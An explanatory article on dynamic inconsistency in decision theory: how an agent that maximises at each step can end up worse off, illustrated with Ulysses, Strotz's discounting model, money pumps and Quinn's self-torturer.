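# Dynamic inconsistency in straightforwardly maximising agents: how choosing the best option at every step can lead to a worse outcome

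## What is a straightforward maximiser, and when does it get the best result?

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when the plan it judges best before acting conflicts with the choices it judges best once it is under way. The economist Robert Strotz wrote about this problem in 1956, and philosophers have since treated it as a question about rational action over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) opens with the central puzzle that a series of choices can serve an agent's concerns badly even when each choice seems to serve them well.

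The standard example comes from Homer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats it as a formal problem. Ulysses must sail past the island of the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay for ever. Before he reaches it, he would most like to hear the song unbound and then continue home to Ithaca. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, with some humiliation, and his last is to stay on the island. Suppose he sails unbound, because that is the only way to get his first choice. When he hears the song, he wants to stay more than he wants anything else, so he stays. He acted on his current preferences both times, but ended up with the outcome he had originally ranked last.

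The song changes what Ulysses wants. In the harder cases, the agent's wants never change and it reasons correctly, but it still ends up with less than it could have had. Those cases are easier to understand if we first see when choosing step by step cannot go wrong.

### Trees, plans and values

A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of choices and chance events, ending in outcomes. A choice point is a place in the tree where the agent must choose what to do. At a chance point, an event outside the agent's control determines what happens next, and each branch has a probability. Ulysses' tree has two choice points. He first chooses whether to use the ropes, and if he sails without them, he later chooses between the island and Ithaca.

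A plan specifies what the agent would do at every choice point it might reach, including those it won't reach if it follows the plan. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) draw attention to this feature of the definition in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. For example, if Ulysses plans to have himself tied up, his plan must still specify what he would do if he were left free. He needs this to judge whether being tied up is the better option. The agent's planning standpoint is its evaluation of whole plans before the first choice.

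Utility is a number that represents how highly the agent ranks an outcome. It need not measure pleasure or self-interest, since someone who cares only about their neighbours has utilities too. When chance affects the outcome of an action, the agent uses expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5.

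A straightforward maximiser is an agent that, at each choice point, takes the option it expects to be best from then on, whatever it planned earlier. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, uses the name for anyone who counts an action as rational just when it maximises expected utility, and calls that view the received theory. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, describes the same rule in order to criticise it. Under this rule, an agent that wants its life to go as well as possible picks whichever action gives its life the best prospects from the moment of acting. Gauthier objects that an agent who always reasons this way will sometimes have a worse life as a result. For example, a farmer has to harvest alone because a neighbour foresees that the farmer would not return the help.

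In the definition, "from then on" means that the agent considers all the future consequences of a choice, not just the immediate ones. It also means that a past promise or plan matters only to the extent that it affects what happens later.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The definition leaves open how the agent forms its expectations about its own later conduct.

A naive agent, which some authors call myopic, assumes it can follow any path through the tree and starts on the one that now looks best, without considering whether it will keep to that path. Ulysses, for example, is naive if he sails unbound, confident of reaching Ithaca.

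Under sophisticated choice, the agent predicts its later choices by reasoning back from the end of the tree, then picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out. A sophisticated Ulysses knows that he will give in to the song if he is unbound. He therefore rules out "sail unbound, then go home", however attractive, and chooses between getting home with some humiliation and staying on the island for good. He orders the crew to tie him up. This is an example of precommitment, which means removing or penalising a later option so that one will not take it.

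Both are straightforward maximisers, because each does what it expects to be best from then on. They differ only in what they expect, and the naive agent's forecast is wrong.

A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out, even at a point where it would prefer something else if it ignored the plan. It therefore doesn't follow the rule of choosing the best option at every step. The philosophers Edward McClennen, Michael Bratman and Gauthier have all defended versions of this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory does not count Ulysses as an example, even if he sails past the island by willpower, because his attitudes have changed. Its main candidates are agents whose attitudes to risk depart from expected utility.

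### A tree in which nothing goes wrong

A simple decision tree has two choice points and no chance events. At the first, the agent can stop, which is worth 5, or go on to the second, where it chooses between X, worth 8, and Y, worth 3.

The agent reasons back from the end. At the second choice point it will compare 8 with 3 and take X. Going on is therefore worth 8 at the start, rather than an average of 8 and 3, because the agent will not choose at random. The first choice is between 8 and 5, so the agent goes on. It then takes X, as it forecast, and gets the best outcome in the tree.

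A naive agent also reaches X. It sees that going on and then choosing X is the best plan, goes on, and finds that X still looks best. A resolute agent adopts the same plan and never needs resolve to carry it out. All three ways of choosing therefore lead to the same behaviour in this tree.

The same method works when chance is involved, though the arithmetic is more complicated. Suppose instead that going on leads to a fair coin toss. Heads leads to the choice between X and Y as before, and tails ends the problem with a payoff of 4.

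| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Go on, then X | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Go on, then Y | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

After heads the agent would take X, so heads is worth 8, the toss is worth 6, and going on is better than stopping. Half the time the agent will end with 4, which is less than it would have got by stopping, but this is bad luck that no way of choosing can prevent. The puzzle is about agents that follow a worse plan when the tree contained a better one, judged by a standard they could have applied in advance.

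### Why the steps add up

These trees are not special. In any finite tree, an agent that takes the best option at every choice point carries out a plan that no other plan beats, provided that six assumptions hold:

1. The agent's ranking of outcomes stays the same over time.
2. The ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that of any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent; transitive means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
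3. The agent values gambles by expected utility and updates its probabilities in the ordinary way. When it learns something, it moves to the probabilities it already held conditional on learning that.
4. Nothing earlier in the tree depends on what anyone expects the agent to do later.
5. No prediction of the agent's choice has already fixed the payoffs.
6. The agent remembers what it has done and knows where in the tree it is.

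The proof works backwards. Give every point n in the tree a value V(n). The value of an outcome is its utility. For the other points:

- at a choice point, V(n) is the highest value among the points its options lead to;
- at a chance point, V(n) = p₁V(n₁) + p₂V(n₂) + …, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the points that may come next and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities.

No plan followed from n onwards has an expected utility above V(n), and an agent who chooses the highest-valued option at each step gets exactly V(n). This is trivially true at an outcome, where nothing is left to choose. Suppose it is true at every point after n. If n is a chance point, a plan's expected utility is the weighted average of what it yields on each branch. No branch can yield more than its value, so the average cannot exceed V(n). If n is a choice point, the plan takes one option and gets at most the value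 of the point that option leads to. V(n) is the highest of these values, so the plan cannot get more than V(n). In both cases, the agent who chooses step by step gets exactly V(n). Because the tree is finite, repeating the argument extends it back to the first point, which proves that no plan for the whole tree has a higher expected utility than choosing the highest-valued option at each step.

The proof relies on each assumption. A constant ranking means that a single V applies to the whole tree, so the agent maximises the same quantity at the second choice point that it was counting on at the first. The proof fails for Ulysses because his ranking changes. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a highest value exists and that the chain of "at most" comparisons holds. The chance step requires expected utility, which ensures that improving one branch while leaving the others unchanged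 always improves the whole gamble. Ordinary updating keeps the agent's later odds consistent with the odds it started with.

The assumptions about expectations and predictions are both needed because the proof compares options at one point while holding the rest of the tree fixed. If a neighbour decides whether to help by guessing what the agent will do afterwards, the odds of the agent ever facing that later choice depend on what it would choose, and the rest of the tree is no longer fixed. MacIntosh draws a matching distinction between "parametric" situations, where only the agent's own actions influence the outcome, and "strategic" ones, where other agents respond to their predictions of its choice. The received theory looks plausible in parametric situations, and the dispute is about strategic ones.

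Memory matters because the proof treats each choice point separately, but an agent that cannot tell two points apart has to do the same thing at both. An agent that forgets its own earlier move faces a different problem. In a two-step example from Piccione and Rubinstein, such an agent can settle on an inferior pair of actions, even though each action is the best choice if the agent expects to take the other.

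Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, built a method of calculation on the backward equations. His "principle of optimality" holds that, whatever the first decisions were, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the situation they have produced. This explains why the naive agent does no worse when the six assumptions hold. The rest of its plan is still best at each later point it reaches, so the agent either follows the plan, as it assumed without checking that it would, or at worst switches to an equally good one. Bellman's own motive was practical. A tree with five two-way choices in a row has 31 choice points and more than two billion plans, but reasoning backwards takes only 31 comparisons.

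He also warned that when a process has no end, one must first show that a maximum exists. For example, if a prize grows every day an agent waits and there is no last day, the agent has no best plan, because collecting a day later would always be better.

Piccione and Rubinstein cite the well-known result that, for an agent with perfect recall, a plan is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. A plan is time consistent if, at every point the agent actually reaches, no different plan for the remainder would bring a higher expected payoff. They add a handier test, the "no single improvement" property. A plan is optimal if changing one action at one choice point, supposing the agent gets there, never helps. The test must cover every choice point, including those the plan avoids. In the tree without the coin, the plan "stop, but take Y if I ever go on" passes at the first choice point, because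 going on and then taking Y would bring only 3. It fails at the second, which the plan never reaches, because swapping Y for X would raise the payoff from 3 to 8.

With perfect recall, it therefore makes no difference whether the agent decides everything in advance or one step at a time. In a follow-up to their paper, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) include whether there is a planning stage at all among the questions that don't matter unless memory fails.

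An agent that breaks an assumption can still do well in some decision trees. Ulysses, for example, would have got home safely by a route without Sirens. But the economist Peter Hammond proved a partial converse, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory reports: only a fully Bayesian agent, one that maximises expected utility and updates in the ordinary way, can count on following the path it judges best at the outset in every tree. Critics dispute the argument's notion of consistency, and defenders of resolute choice reject its assumption that the agent chooses in the sophisticated way.

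Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, describes dynamic consistency as a match between planned and actual behaviour, and notes that a theorist can guarantee it by construction. The theorist treats the rest of the decision tree at each choice point as a new tree and looks only at what the agent does there, so there is no earlier plan for the behaviour to contradict. This is a legitimate way to build a theory, but it does not change the outcome for Ulysses, who still ends up on the island.

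Hammond also questions the theorem's assumption that the agent has the right decision tree. Chess players, for example, cannot analyse a game to its end, so they cut the tree short and replace the missing branches with estimates. A maximiser whose model leaves out an important possibility can choose disastrously even if it does every calculation correctly. This failure is separate from the puzzle about maximising, which arises even when the model is perfect.

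### Worse in what sense?

To say that a maximiser ends up with a worse result can mean three things, and they do not support equally strong complaints.

An outcome may be worse only by the ranking the agent held when planning. Ulysses on the island has the outcome he ranked last before he sailed, but he now ranks it first. Calling this a failure requires a reason to favour the earlier ranking over the later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice sets aside agents so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns, since inconsistency may be unavoidable for them. It focuses on agents that remain answerable to concerns their own choices have served badly.

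In other cases, the agent ranks the outcome as worse at every time. Gauthier's farmer, for example, would rather exchange help with his neighbour than harvest alone, and he has this preference before, during and after the harvest.

Finally, a plan may be dominated, meaning that some other available plan gives a better result however chance falls. In the tree with the coin, "go on, then Y" gives 3 after heads and 4 after tails, while stopping gives 5 either way. An agent that accepts poor odds can defend its choice by saying that it likes a gamble, but this defence doesn't work for a dominated plan, which is worse whatever the probabilities and whatever the agent's attitude to risk. If the agent's ranking of outcomes also stays constant, the result is worse by that ranking at every time.

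## What happens when its ranking changes between planning and acting?

The backward proof assumed that the agent's ranking of outcomes stays the same. We can drop only that assumption and keep the same small tree. At the first choice point, the agent still ranks X (8) above stopping (5), and stopping above Y (3). At the second, it ranks Y first, X second and stopping last. The tree contains no chance events, and the agent learns nothing new between the two points.

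A naive agent goes on because it plans to take X. At the second choice point it prefers Y and takes it, though Y was worth only 3 by its first ranking. It took what it then thought best at each step, but stopping would have given it 5. A sophisticated agent foresees that going on means ending with Y, so it compares 3 with 5 and stops. An agent that could bind itself at the start to take X, without losing any value by doing so, would go on and get 8.

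Hammond gave a simple example of this structure in 1976, the potential addict. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* sets it out as a tree. Someone would most like to take a drug while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is to refuse it, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he is addicted and prefers carrying on to stopping.

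Thoma (2017) gives a milder case in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*. At the start of a coffee break, a viewer wants to watch one episode of a television show and then get back to work. She would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, she prefers two to one and one to none. When the break is over, her original ranking returns.

| Rank when planning | Small tree | Potential addict | Coffee break | Who ends there |
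|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Take the drug, then stop | One episode | An agent that binds itself |
| Second | Stop | Refuse the drug | No television | A sophisticated agent |
| Third | Y | Addiction | Two episodes | A naive agent |

The viewer comes to regret the second episode, while the addict may never stop preferring the drug. The addict's tastes also change because of something he did, whereas Strotz had studied tastes that change merely because time passes. Lotito explains that Hammond set aside this difference in cause because in either case a preference reverses, and someone who had foreseen the reversal might have chosen differently.

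### Discounting

Ulysses's ranking changes because he hears a song, and the addict's changes because of a drug. It is less obvious why a ranking should reverse when only time has passed. Strotz's explanation relies on discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes.

The standard formula comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts someone consumes in successive periods, and u is the utility of consuming an amount in its own period, the whole sequence is worth

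u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …

where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, each further period of delay takes a tenth off the remaining weight. Economists call this exponential discounting. According to Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Samuelson knew that the formula was restrictive, since it leaves out the pleasures of memory and anticipation.

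The formula gives the value of a sequence as judged from the first period. Strotz asked what happens when the second period becomes the present.

### Strotz's model

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, a paper from a journal volume that ran into 1956, imagines a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume between time 0 and time T. There is no risk, and the person's forecasts of what he will have and want are correct. He chooses a whole path of consumption, with C(t) as the rate at which he consumes at time t. Judged from the present moment τ (tau), the value of a path is

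Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

The term u[C(t), t] is the utility of consuming C(t) at time t. The weight λ (lambda) depends only on t − τ, the distance between t and the present, τ. Present utility counts in full because λ(0) is 1. The integral adds up the weighted utilities over the whole period. As the present moves forward, u stays the same, but each future date gets the weight for a shorter distance.

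At time 0, the person's best plan spreads the stock so that

λ(t) · u_C(t) = constant

where u_C(t) is marginal utility, the extra utility from consuming slightly more at time t. If this product were higher on Thursday than on Tuesday, he could gain by moving a little consumption from Tuesday to Thursday. The best plan leaves no gain of this kind to make. (Strotz assumes that each extra unit consumed at a given time adds less than the one before.)

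Now let the person reconsider at a later time τ. He can't change what he has already consumed, so he divides up what remains. The condition for the best plan becomes

λ(t − τ) · u_C(t) = constant

for all the remaining dates. The weights have moved, so the best path from here on may differ from the rest of the old one. Strotz warns that all we really know about the original plan is that the person will start to follow it. If he reconsiders every so often, he follows the opening stretch of one plan, then the opening stretch of the next. If he reconsiders continuously, each plan governs only the instant at which he makes it.

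When will he confirm his old plan instead? Suppose that the same path satisfies both conditions. Call the first constant A and the second B, and divide the second equation by the first. The marginal utilities cancel, leaving

λ(t − τ) / λ(t) = B / A

for every remaining date t. So moving the present forward must multiply all the remaining weights by the same number. To find that number, set t equal to τ. Since λ(0) is 1, B/A must be 1/λ(τ), and therefore

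λ(t) = λ(τ) · λ(t − τ)

The weight for a long delay is the product of the weights for its parts. If a delay of one day has weight k, then two days must have weight k², three days k³, and in general λ(t) = kᵗ. Strotz gets the same result with calculus, by showing that λ must fall at a constant proportional rate.

The converse is easier to prove. If λ(t) = k^t, then moving the present forward by τ multiplies every weight by k^(−τ). Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change which path ranks highest, so the person confirms his plan whenever he reconsiders it. Strotz calls this the harmony case. It is Samuelson's exponential discounting, with k in place of δ. The result also holds if utility depends on past or expected consumption, provided that the present date affects the problem only by shifting the weights.

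The theorem identifies the discount function that keeps plans stable, but as Strotz himself says, it gives no reason why a person should have such a special function. A stable plan can also be imprudent: someone with k at 0.1 per day would use up most of his stock almost immediately, exactly as planned. Strotz credits a colleague with observing that an inconsistent spendthrift may live more cautiously than a consistent planner with a low k. Philosophers still dispute how people should discount future utility, and Callender (2021) attacks the conventional wisdom on the question.

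### Dates and distances

People can give a future day special weight because of its date or because of how far away it is, and only the second reason upsets their plans. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on 26 September, which he may care about because that day is his birthday or because it is a certain number of weeks away. If the birthday is the reason, the weight belongs to the date and stays the same as the day approaches. In the formula, it is part of u[C(t), t], where τ does not appear. If distance is the reason, the weight is part of λ(t − τ) and will probably rise as the day gets closer. Strotz thought economists had overlooked the distinction because it makes no difference in a theory that keeps the present date fixed.

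An agent can have a reward of 6 on day one or 10 on day two, and it counts any reward later than today at half its value, however long the delay. On day zero it values the 10 at 5 and the 6 at 3, so it plans to wait for the 10. On day one the 6 counts in full while the 10 still counts as 5, so the agent takes the 6.

| How the agent discounts | Values on day zero | Values on day one | What it does |
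|---|---|---|---|
| Halves everything later than today | 3 against 5 | 6 against 5 | Plans to wait, then takes the 6 |
| Halves once for each day of delay | 3 against 2.5 | 6 against 5 | Plans to take the 6, and does |
| Takes off a tenth for each day of delay | 5.4 against 8.1 | 6 against 9 | Plans to wait, and does |
| Halves days one and two because of their dates | 3 against 5 | 3 against 5 | Plans to wait, and does |

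The first agent breaks the product rule. If one day's delay halves a reward's value, two days' delay should quarter it, but this agent only halves it. When day one arrives, the agent stops discounting the smaller reward but still halves the larger one. The second agent is more impatient than the first and never changes its mind, so impatience alone doesn't cause the reversal. The fourth agent has the same values as the first on day zero, but its discount depends on the date rather than the delay, so it still applies when day one becomes today.

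Adding one option turns this into the changed tree. Suppose the first agent can settle irrevocably on day zero for 8 on day two, which it values at 4. On day one it will prefer 6 that day to 10 on day two, and 10 on day two to 8 on day two. A naive agent doesn't settle and ends up with the 6, which it valued at 3 on day zero, while a sophisticated agent settles for the 8. If the sophisticated agent could bind itself to wait, it would get the 10.

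The rule of halving everything later than today is a simple case of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the leading model in behavioural economics. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, write it for three periods as

u(x₁) + β[δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃)]

The number β (beta) scales the weight of everything after the present. When β is 1, the formula is exponential. When it is below 1, the agent has present bias, which means it gives the present extra weight over all later times. The agent in the example has β = ½ and δ = 1.

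Psychologists more often use hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience declines gradually with distance (Cheung, 2024). The reversal can come at different times in the two models. Suppose the choice is between a reward of 7 and a reward of 10 a day later, and a hyperbolic agent divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it comes. Two days before the smaller reward is due, the agent values the 7 at 2.33 and the 10 at 2.5. One day before, the values are 3.5 and 3.33, so it already prefers the 7, whereas the present-biased agent switches only on the day itself.

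Strotz supposed that most people are born with a discount function that overvalues the near future, and that many learn through their upbringing not to act on it. His evidence was anecdotal. He noted that people resolve to start saving next month, that the US Army gave volunteers a furlough starting the day they enlisted, and that car dealers advertised that buyers would owe nothing for two months. Each of these has other possible explanations. Shefrin reports that later experiments also favour a hyperbolic function over an exponential one, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that some of the departure from exponential discounting may come from attitudes to risk and uncertainty.

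### Why should the earlier ranking count?

Like Ulysses on the island, the agent that takes the 6 has done worse only according to a ranking it no longer holds.

Strotz did not think the change of mind was a fault. He thought it was not rational to keep to a plan just because it was once the best one, and he saw "nothing patently irrational" about a person who is in conflict with himself over time. But he thought a rational person would take the conflict into account, by precommitting or by planning only what he will later carry out. His criticism therefore applies to the naive agent's forecast of what it will do, not to its final choice.

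Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared this to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest decides how to divide each year's proceeds, and everyone knows that one brother will die each year, the oldest first. Each head of the family cares about all the brothers but weights them differently, so how the family wants to divide the money depends on who is in charge that year. Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's own preferences should settle what is good for them, has no meaning for choices spread over time.

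Thoma describes the difficulty in terms of instrumental rationality, which means acting well in light of one's own ends. Many theorists assume that an agent's current preferences over outcomes set the standard, so the standard changes when the preferences do. On this view, after the first episode, watching a second is the best thing the viewer can do by the only standard she has. To say that she does worse by her own standards, we have to judge her by something of hers that hasn't changed.

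Her underlying concerns may not have changed when her ranking did. She may have wanted to finish her work all along, in which case her preference for a second episode misrepresents what she cares about and watching it is an ordinary mistake. The return of her original ranking after the break is some evidence for this. But if her underlying concerns did change, the earlier ranking has no special authority. Thoma also describes a case, taken from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which the momentary preference may be the better guide. A woman makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. It would be odd to insist that the plan reflects what she cares about merely because it came first or because she might return to it.

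Another defence of the planning standpoint appeals to distance in time. Strotz thought that a Mr Smith of the mid-1950s was as well placed as anybody to weigh the interests of the Mr Smith of 1960 against those of the Mr Smith of 1970. Leaving risk aside, he would therefore let people bind themselves as long as the binding period began a couple of years away. He worried about choices that bring immediate pleasure but have bad consequences later. This defence gives the early ranking authority because it is detached, so it would give none to a plan made under temptation. It also assumes that closeness distorts judgement, although in the labour ward closeness may inform it. Strotz himself thought the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

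Whether the later choice counts as a failure may also depend on whether the agent is the person at that moment or the person over time. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, considers someone who wants one biscuit with her coffee and will want a second as soon as she has eaten the first. Her rankings are the same as the television viewer's. When she wants the second biscuit, she can ask what she should do now, or what she should do as a person who lasts through time. Gold argues that giving in can be instrumentally rational if she asks the first question, and resisting can be if she asks the second. Showing that she ought to resist requires a reason other than instrumental rationality.

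Without an agreed standard, it is also hard to say which type of agent does best. He and Zhou (2021) suggest in *Who Are I* that the comparison may not be meaningful, and that a naive strategy is not always worse for long-run utility.

The sophisticated agent's outcome can be judged without favouring either of its rankings. In the changed tree, the two rankings disagree about whether Y is better than stopping, but both put X above stopping, which is what the sophisticated agent does. Gold calls the matching result in the biscuit case perverse, because the person eats no biscuits even though at every moment she would rather have one than none. Shefrin reports a general result for hyperbolic discounting that some other plan is better than the sophisticated agent's plan by every utility function the person holds over a lifetime. The naive agent's outcome is last by its first ranking but first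 by its second, so no alternative is better by both.

### Can anyone observe an abandoned plan?

In the changed tree, the naive agent goes on and takes Y, as would an agent that had ranked Y first from the start. An economist watching it could not detect the inconsistency, because the only sign of it was the plan to take X, which the agent never carried out. The sophisticated agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the inconsistency either, since an agent that simply liked stopping would also stop.

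Echenique and Tserenjigmid ask what choices can reveal when nobody can observe the plans behind them. They conclude that an observer needs to see the same person choose from several different sets of options. Their abstract examples can be restated as a choice of lunch. Cafés A and B both serve soup and salad. On Monday only B also has cake, and on Tuesday only A does. Assume that the customer is never indifferent between two meals, and that she may care which café she eats in.

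Suppose first that on each day she goes to the café without cake and orders soup. A naive customer could not do this. She went to A on Monday, so she must have ranked the meal she planned to eat there above everything at B. She went to B on Tuesday, so she must have ranked some meal there above everything at A, including the one she had planned on Monday. These can't both be true. A sophisticated customer could do it, because she knows she would order the cake if it were there and does not want to.

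Suppose instead that she goes to the café with cake both times, but orders soup at B on Monday and salad at A on Tuesday. This time sophistication cannot explain her choices. She chose soup at B when cake was available, so she could predict that she would choose it there on Tuesday too, yet she went to A for salad. If she were sophisticated, she would have to rank salad at A above soup at B, but the same reasoning applied to Monday gives the opposite ranking. A naive customer could have made these choices by setting out for cake on both days and changing her mind at the counter. Nobody saw her plan, but her choices suggest it, since an agent with a single constant ranking could not have made them either.

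Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn these patterns into exact tests. If the person never makes the same first move twice in the data, one condition holds exactly when naive choice can explain all the observed choices, and another holds exactly when sophisticated choice can. The tests suit laboratory experiments, in which people make many choices. Testing is harder with household surveys, which usually record one stream of spending per consumer. An earlier method by Blow, Browning and Crawford checks whether such a stream satisfies the equations that a sophisticated, present-biased consumer's best choice must satisfy. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this check is too lenient. In one of their examples, a stream passes even though the consumer could have chosen a slightly different one that was better by her first-period preferences.

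Experimenters can also ask people what they plan to choose, then bring them back later to choose again. Echenique and Tserenjigmid say that such experiments are notoriously difficult to run, and that it isn't always clear what to infer from a revised choice. Sometimes behaviour alone may not show whether tastes have changed. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which a naive and a sophisticated consumer with changing tastes both buy exactly what a consumer with constant tastes would buy.

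## Can steps that each look right add up to a bad result?

An agent's choices can also lead to a worse outcome when its preferences never change. This can happen if its preferences run in a circle, if it cannot rank some of its options against each other, or if its choices never end. Circular and incomplete preferences violate the assumption that the agent's ranking is complete and transitive. The backward proof also assumes that the tree is finite, which is not true of an endless series of choices.

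### The money pump

An agent has cyclic preferences if, for example, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences can come from sensible comparisons. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz borrows an example about three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, X, Y and Z. Each box holds a red, a blue and a green ball, and the buyer cannot see small differences in shade. The buyer prefers Y to X because Y's blue ball is nicer, Z to Y because Z's green ball is nicer, and X to Z because X's red ball is nicer. In each comparison, the balls of the other two colours look the same to the buyer.

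Donald Davidson and two colleagues argued in 1955 that other people can take money from an agent with cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He would pay a dollar to exchange any of them for the one he prefers to it. He owns C and has $100 when a dealer makes him three offers.

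| Trades made | What Alex has | Next offer | Why he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C and $100 | B for C and a dollar | He prefers B to C |
| 1 | B and $99 | A for B and a dollar | He prefers A to B |
| 2 | A and $98 | C for A and a dollar | He prefers C to A |
| 3 | C and $97 | | |

Alex has paid $3 to get his own computer back. If he had refused every offer, he would have the same computer and all his money, so he has carried out a dominated plan. Philosophers call this set-up a money pump because the dealer can now repeat the offers and take more of his money.

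But Alex did not know what the dealer would offer next. As Rabinowicz points out, it isn't irrational to lose to someone who knows more than you do, so the test is fair only if Alex knows about all three offers in advance.

Suppose he does know, and that refusing an offer ends the trading. He reasons back from the last offer. If he gets that far, he will accept, because he will prefer C and $97 to A and $98. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with C and $97, and he would rather keep B and $99, so he will refuse it. Accepting the first offer then means ending with B and $99, which he prefers to C and $100, so he makes that trade and no others.

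### A pump that works despite foresight

In 1997 Rabinowicz found that a small change to the set-up defeats this strategy. The dealer now makes three offers whatever happens, and repeats any offer that Alex refuses. Alex knows this from the start, and again he reasons backwards:

- In the last round he will trade whatever he has, because he gets a computer he prefers and no more offers can follow.
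- In the second round he knows that he will trade in the last round in any case. If he has already traded once, he is choosing between three trades in total and two, and he prefers C and $97 to A and $98. If he hasn't traded yet, he is choosing between two trades and one, and he prefers A and $98 to B and $99. Either way he accepts.
- In the first round he knows that two more trades will follow, so he is choosing between three trades and two. He accepts.

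Alex foresees every step and still ends with C and $97. Refusing an offer no longer gets him out of the dealings, but only means he makes one trade fewer, and he always prefers the result of one more trade. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with any number of computers and rounds, as long as the small payments never reverse a preference.

The proof's weak point is that, to work out what refusing would lead to, Alex must assume he would go on choosing rationally even after an irrational refusal. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) calls this assumption implausible and offers a pump that doesn't need it. Gustafsson (2022) works through a pump of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In Alex's version, he starts with C, and accepting any offer ends the dealings. The dealer first offers to leave if Alex pays a dollar. If Alex refuses, he can swap C for A free of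 charge. If he refuses that too, he can swap C for B free of charge.

At the third offer, Alex would take B because he prefers it to C. The second offer is therefore a choice between A and B, and he would take A. The first is a choice between A and paying a dollar to keep C, and he prefers to pay. He therefore pays a dollar for a computer he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. Every choice his reasoning recommends would end the dealings, so he never has to trust himself to choose well after a mistake. Gustafsson adds earlier rounds until the agent pays more than a million dollars.

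Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. Paying the dollar was reasonable given Alex's preferences, so the fault must lie in the preferences themselves. It doesn't matter that Alex will probably never meet such a dealer, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations they face. Gustafsson uses similar money pumps against preferences that violate independence.

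Rabinowicz agrees that Alex is exploitable but denies that this alone makes him irrational. We also have to ask what reasons someone has for their preferences, and the buyer of the ornaments has a reason for each one. Rabinowicz compares the case to a married couple who share their property. The wife ranks Y first, X second and Z last, while her husband prefers Z to Y. A dealer can trade with the wife, then the husband, then the wife again, and leave the couple with what they started with and less money. Neither has cyclic preferences, and neither has acted irrationally. Rabinowicz thinks one person at different times may be no better coordinated than the couple and still be rational at each moment.

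The comparison isn't perfect, because the couple loses money through a disagreement, whereas Alex wants the same things throughout. The two philosophers disagree about his preferences, but both accept that Alex can foresee everything, take the option he expects to be best at every step, and still end up with an outcome he ranks below one he could have had.

### The self-torturer

An agent with cyclic preferences can end up with a bad result even without a dealer. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in 1993, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets it out in full. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each setting raises the current so little that he cannot feel the difference from the one before. But he can tell distant settings apart, and the highest cause excruciating pain.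 Once a week he can compare all the settings, then must return to the one he was on and decide whether to go up by one. If he does, he gets $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down.

Each week he prefers to go up, because he will be $10,000 richer and feel no worse. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in agony. He would rather have stayed at 0 without the money. Quinn thought that most of us are like this man in some way. For example, we enjoy one more bite of food and it makes no visible difference to our weight, but many such bites together visibly increase it.

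Looking ahead may not help him. Suppose, for simplicity, that he would accept a rise of up to 99 settings for the money that comes with it, but not a rise of 100 or more. Reasoning back from the top, he sees that from any setting above 900 he would go on to 1,000. At 900 he would therefore face a rise of 100, so he would stop there. By the same reasoning he would also stop at 800, 700, and so on down to 0, so he never starts and gets nothing. If the dial ended at 999 instead, he would stop at 99 with $990,000. The result depends on where the dial ends, which has nothing to do with how much pain he thinks the money is worth.

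It is also hard to say why setting 1,000 counts as a bad result. The man prefers 0 to 1,000, but he also prefers 1 to 0, and because his preferences form a cycle, for every setting there is another he prefers. If that were enough to make a result bad, every setting would be bad. MacIntosh has pointed out that the puzzle relies on the idea of an unacceptable situation, and that this idea needs explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Andreou (2023) explains it by saying that people have "subjective appraisal responses" to outcomes as well as preferences, and that instrumental rationality must take account of both. The man can find agony unacceptable and slight discomfort acceptable, even though in each case there is another setting he prefers.

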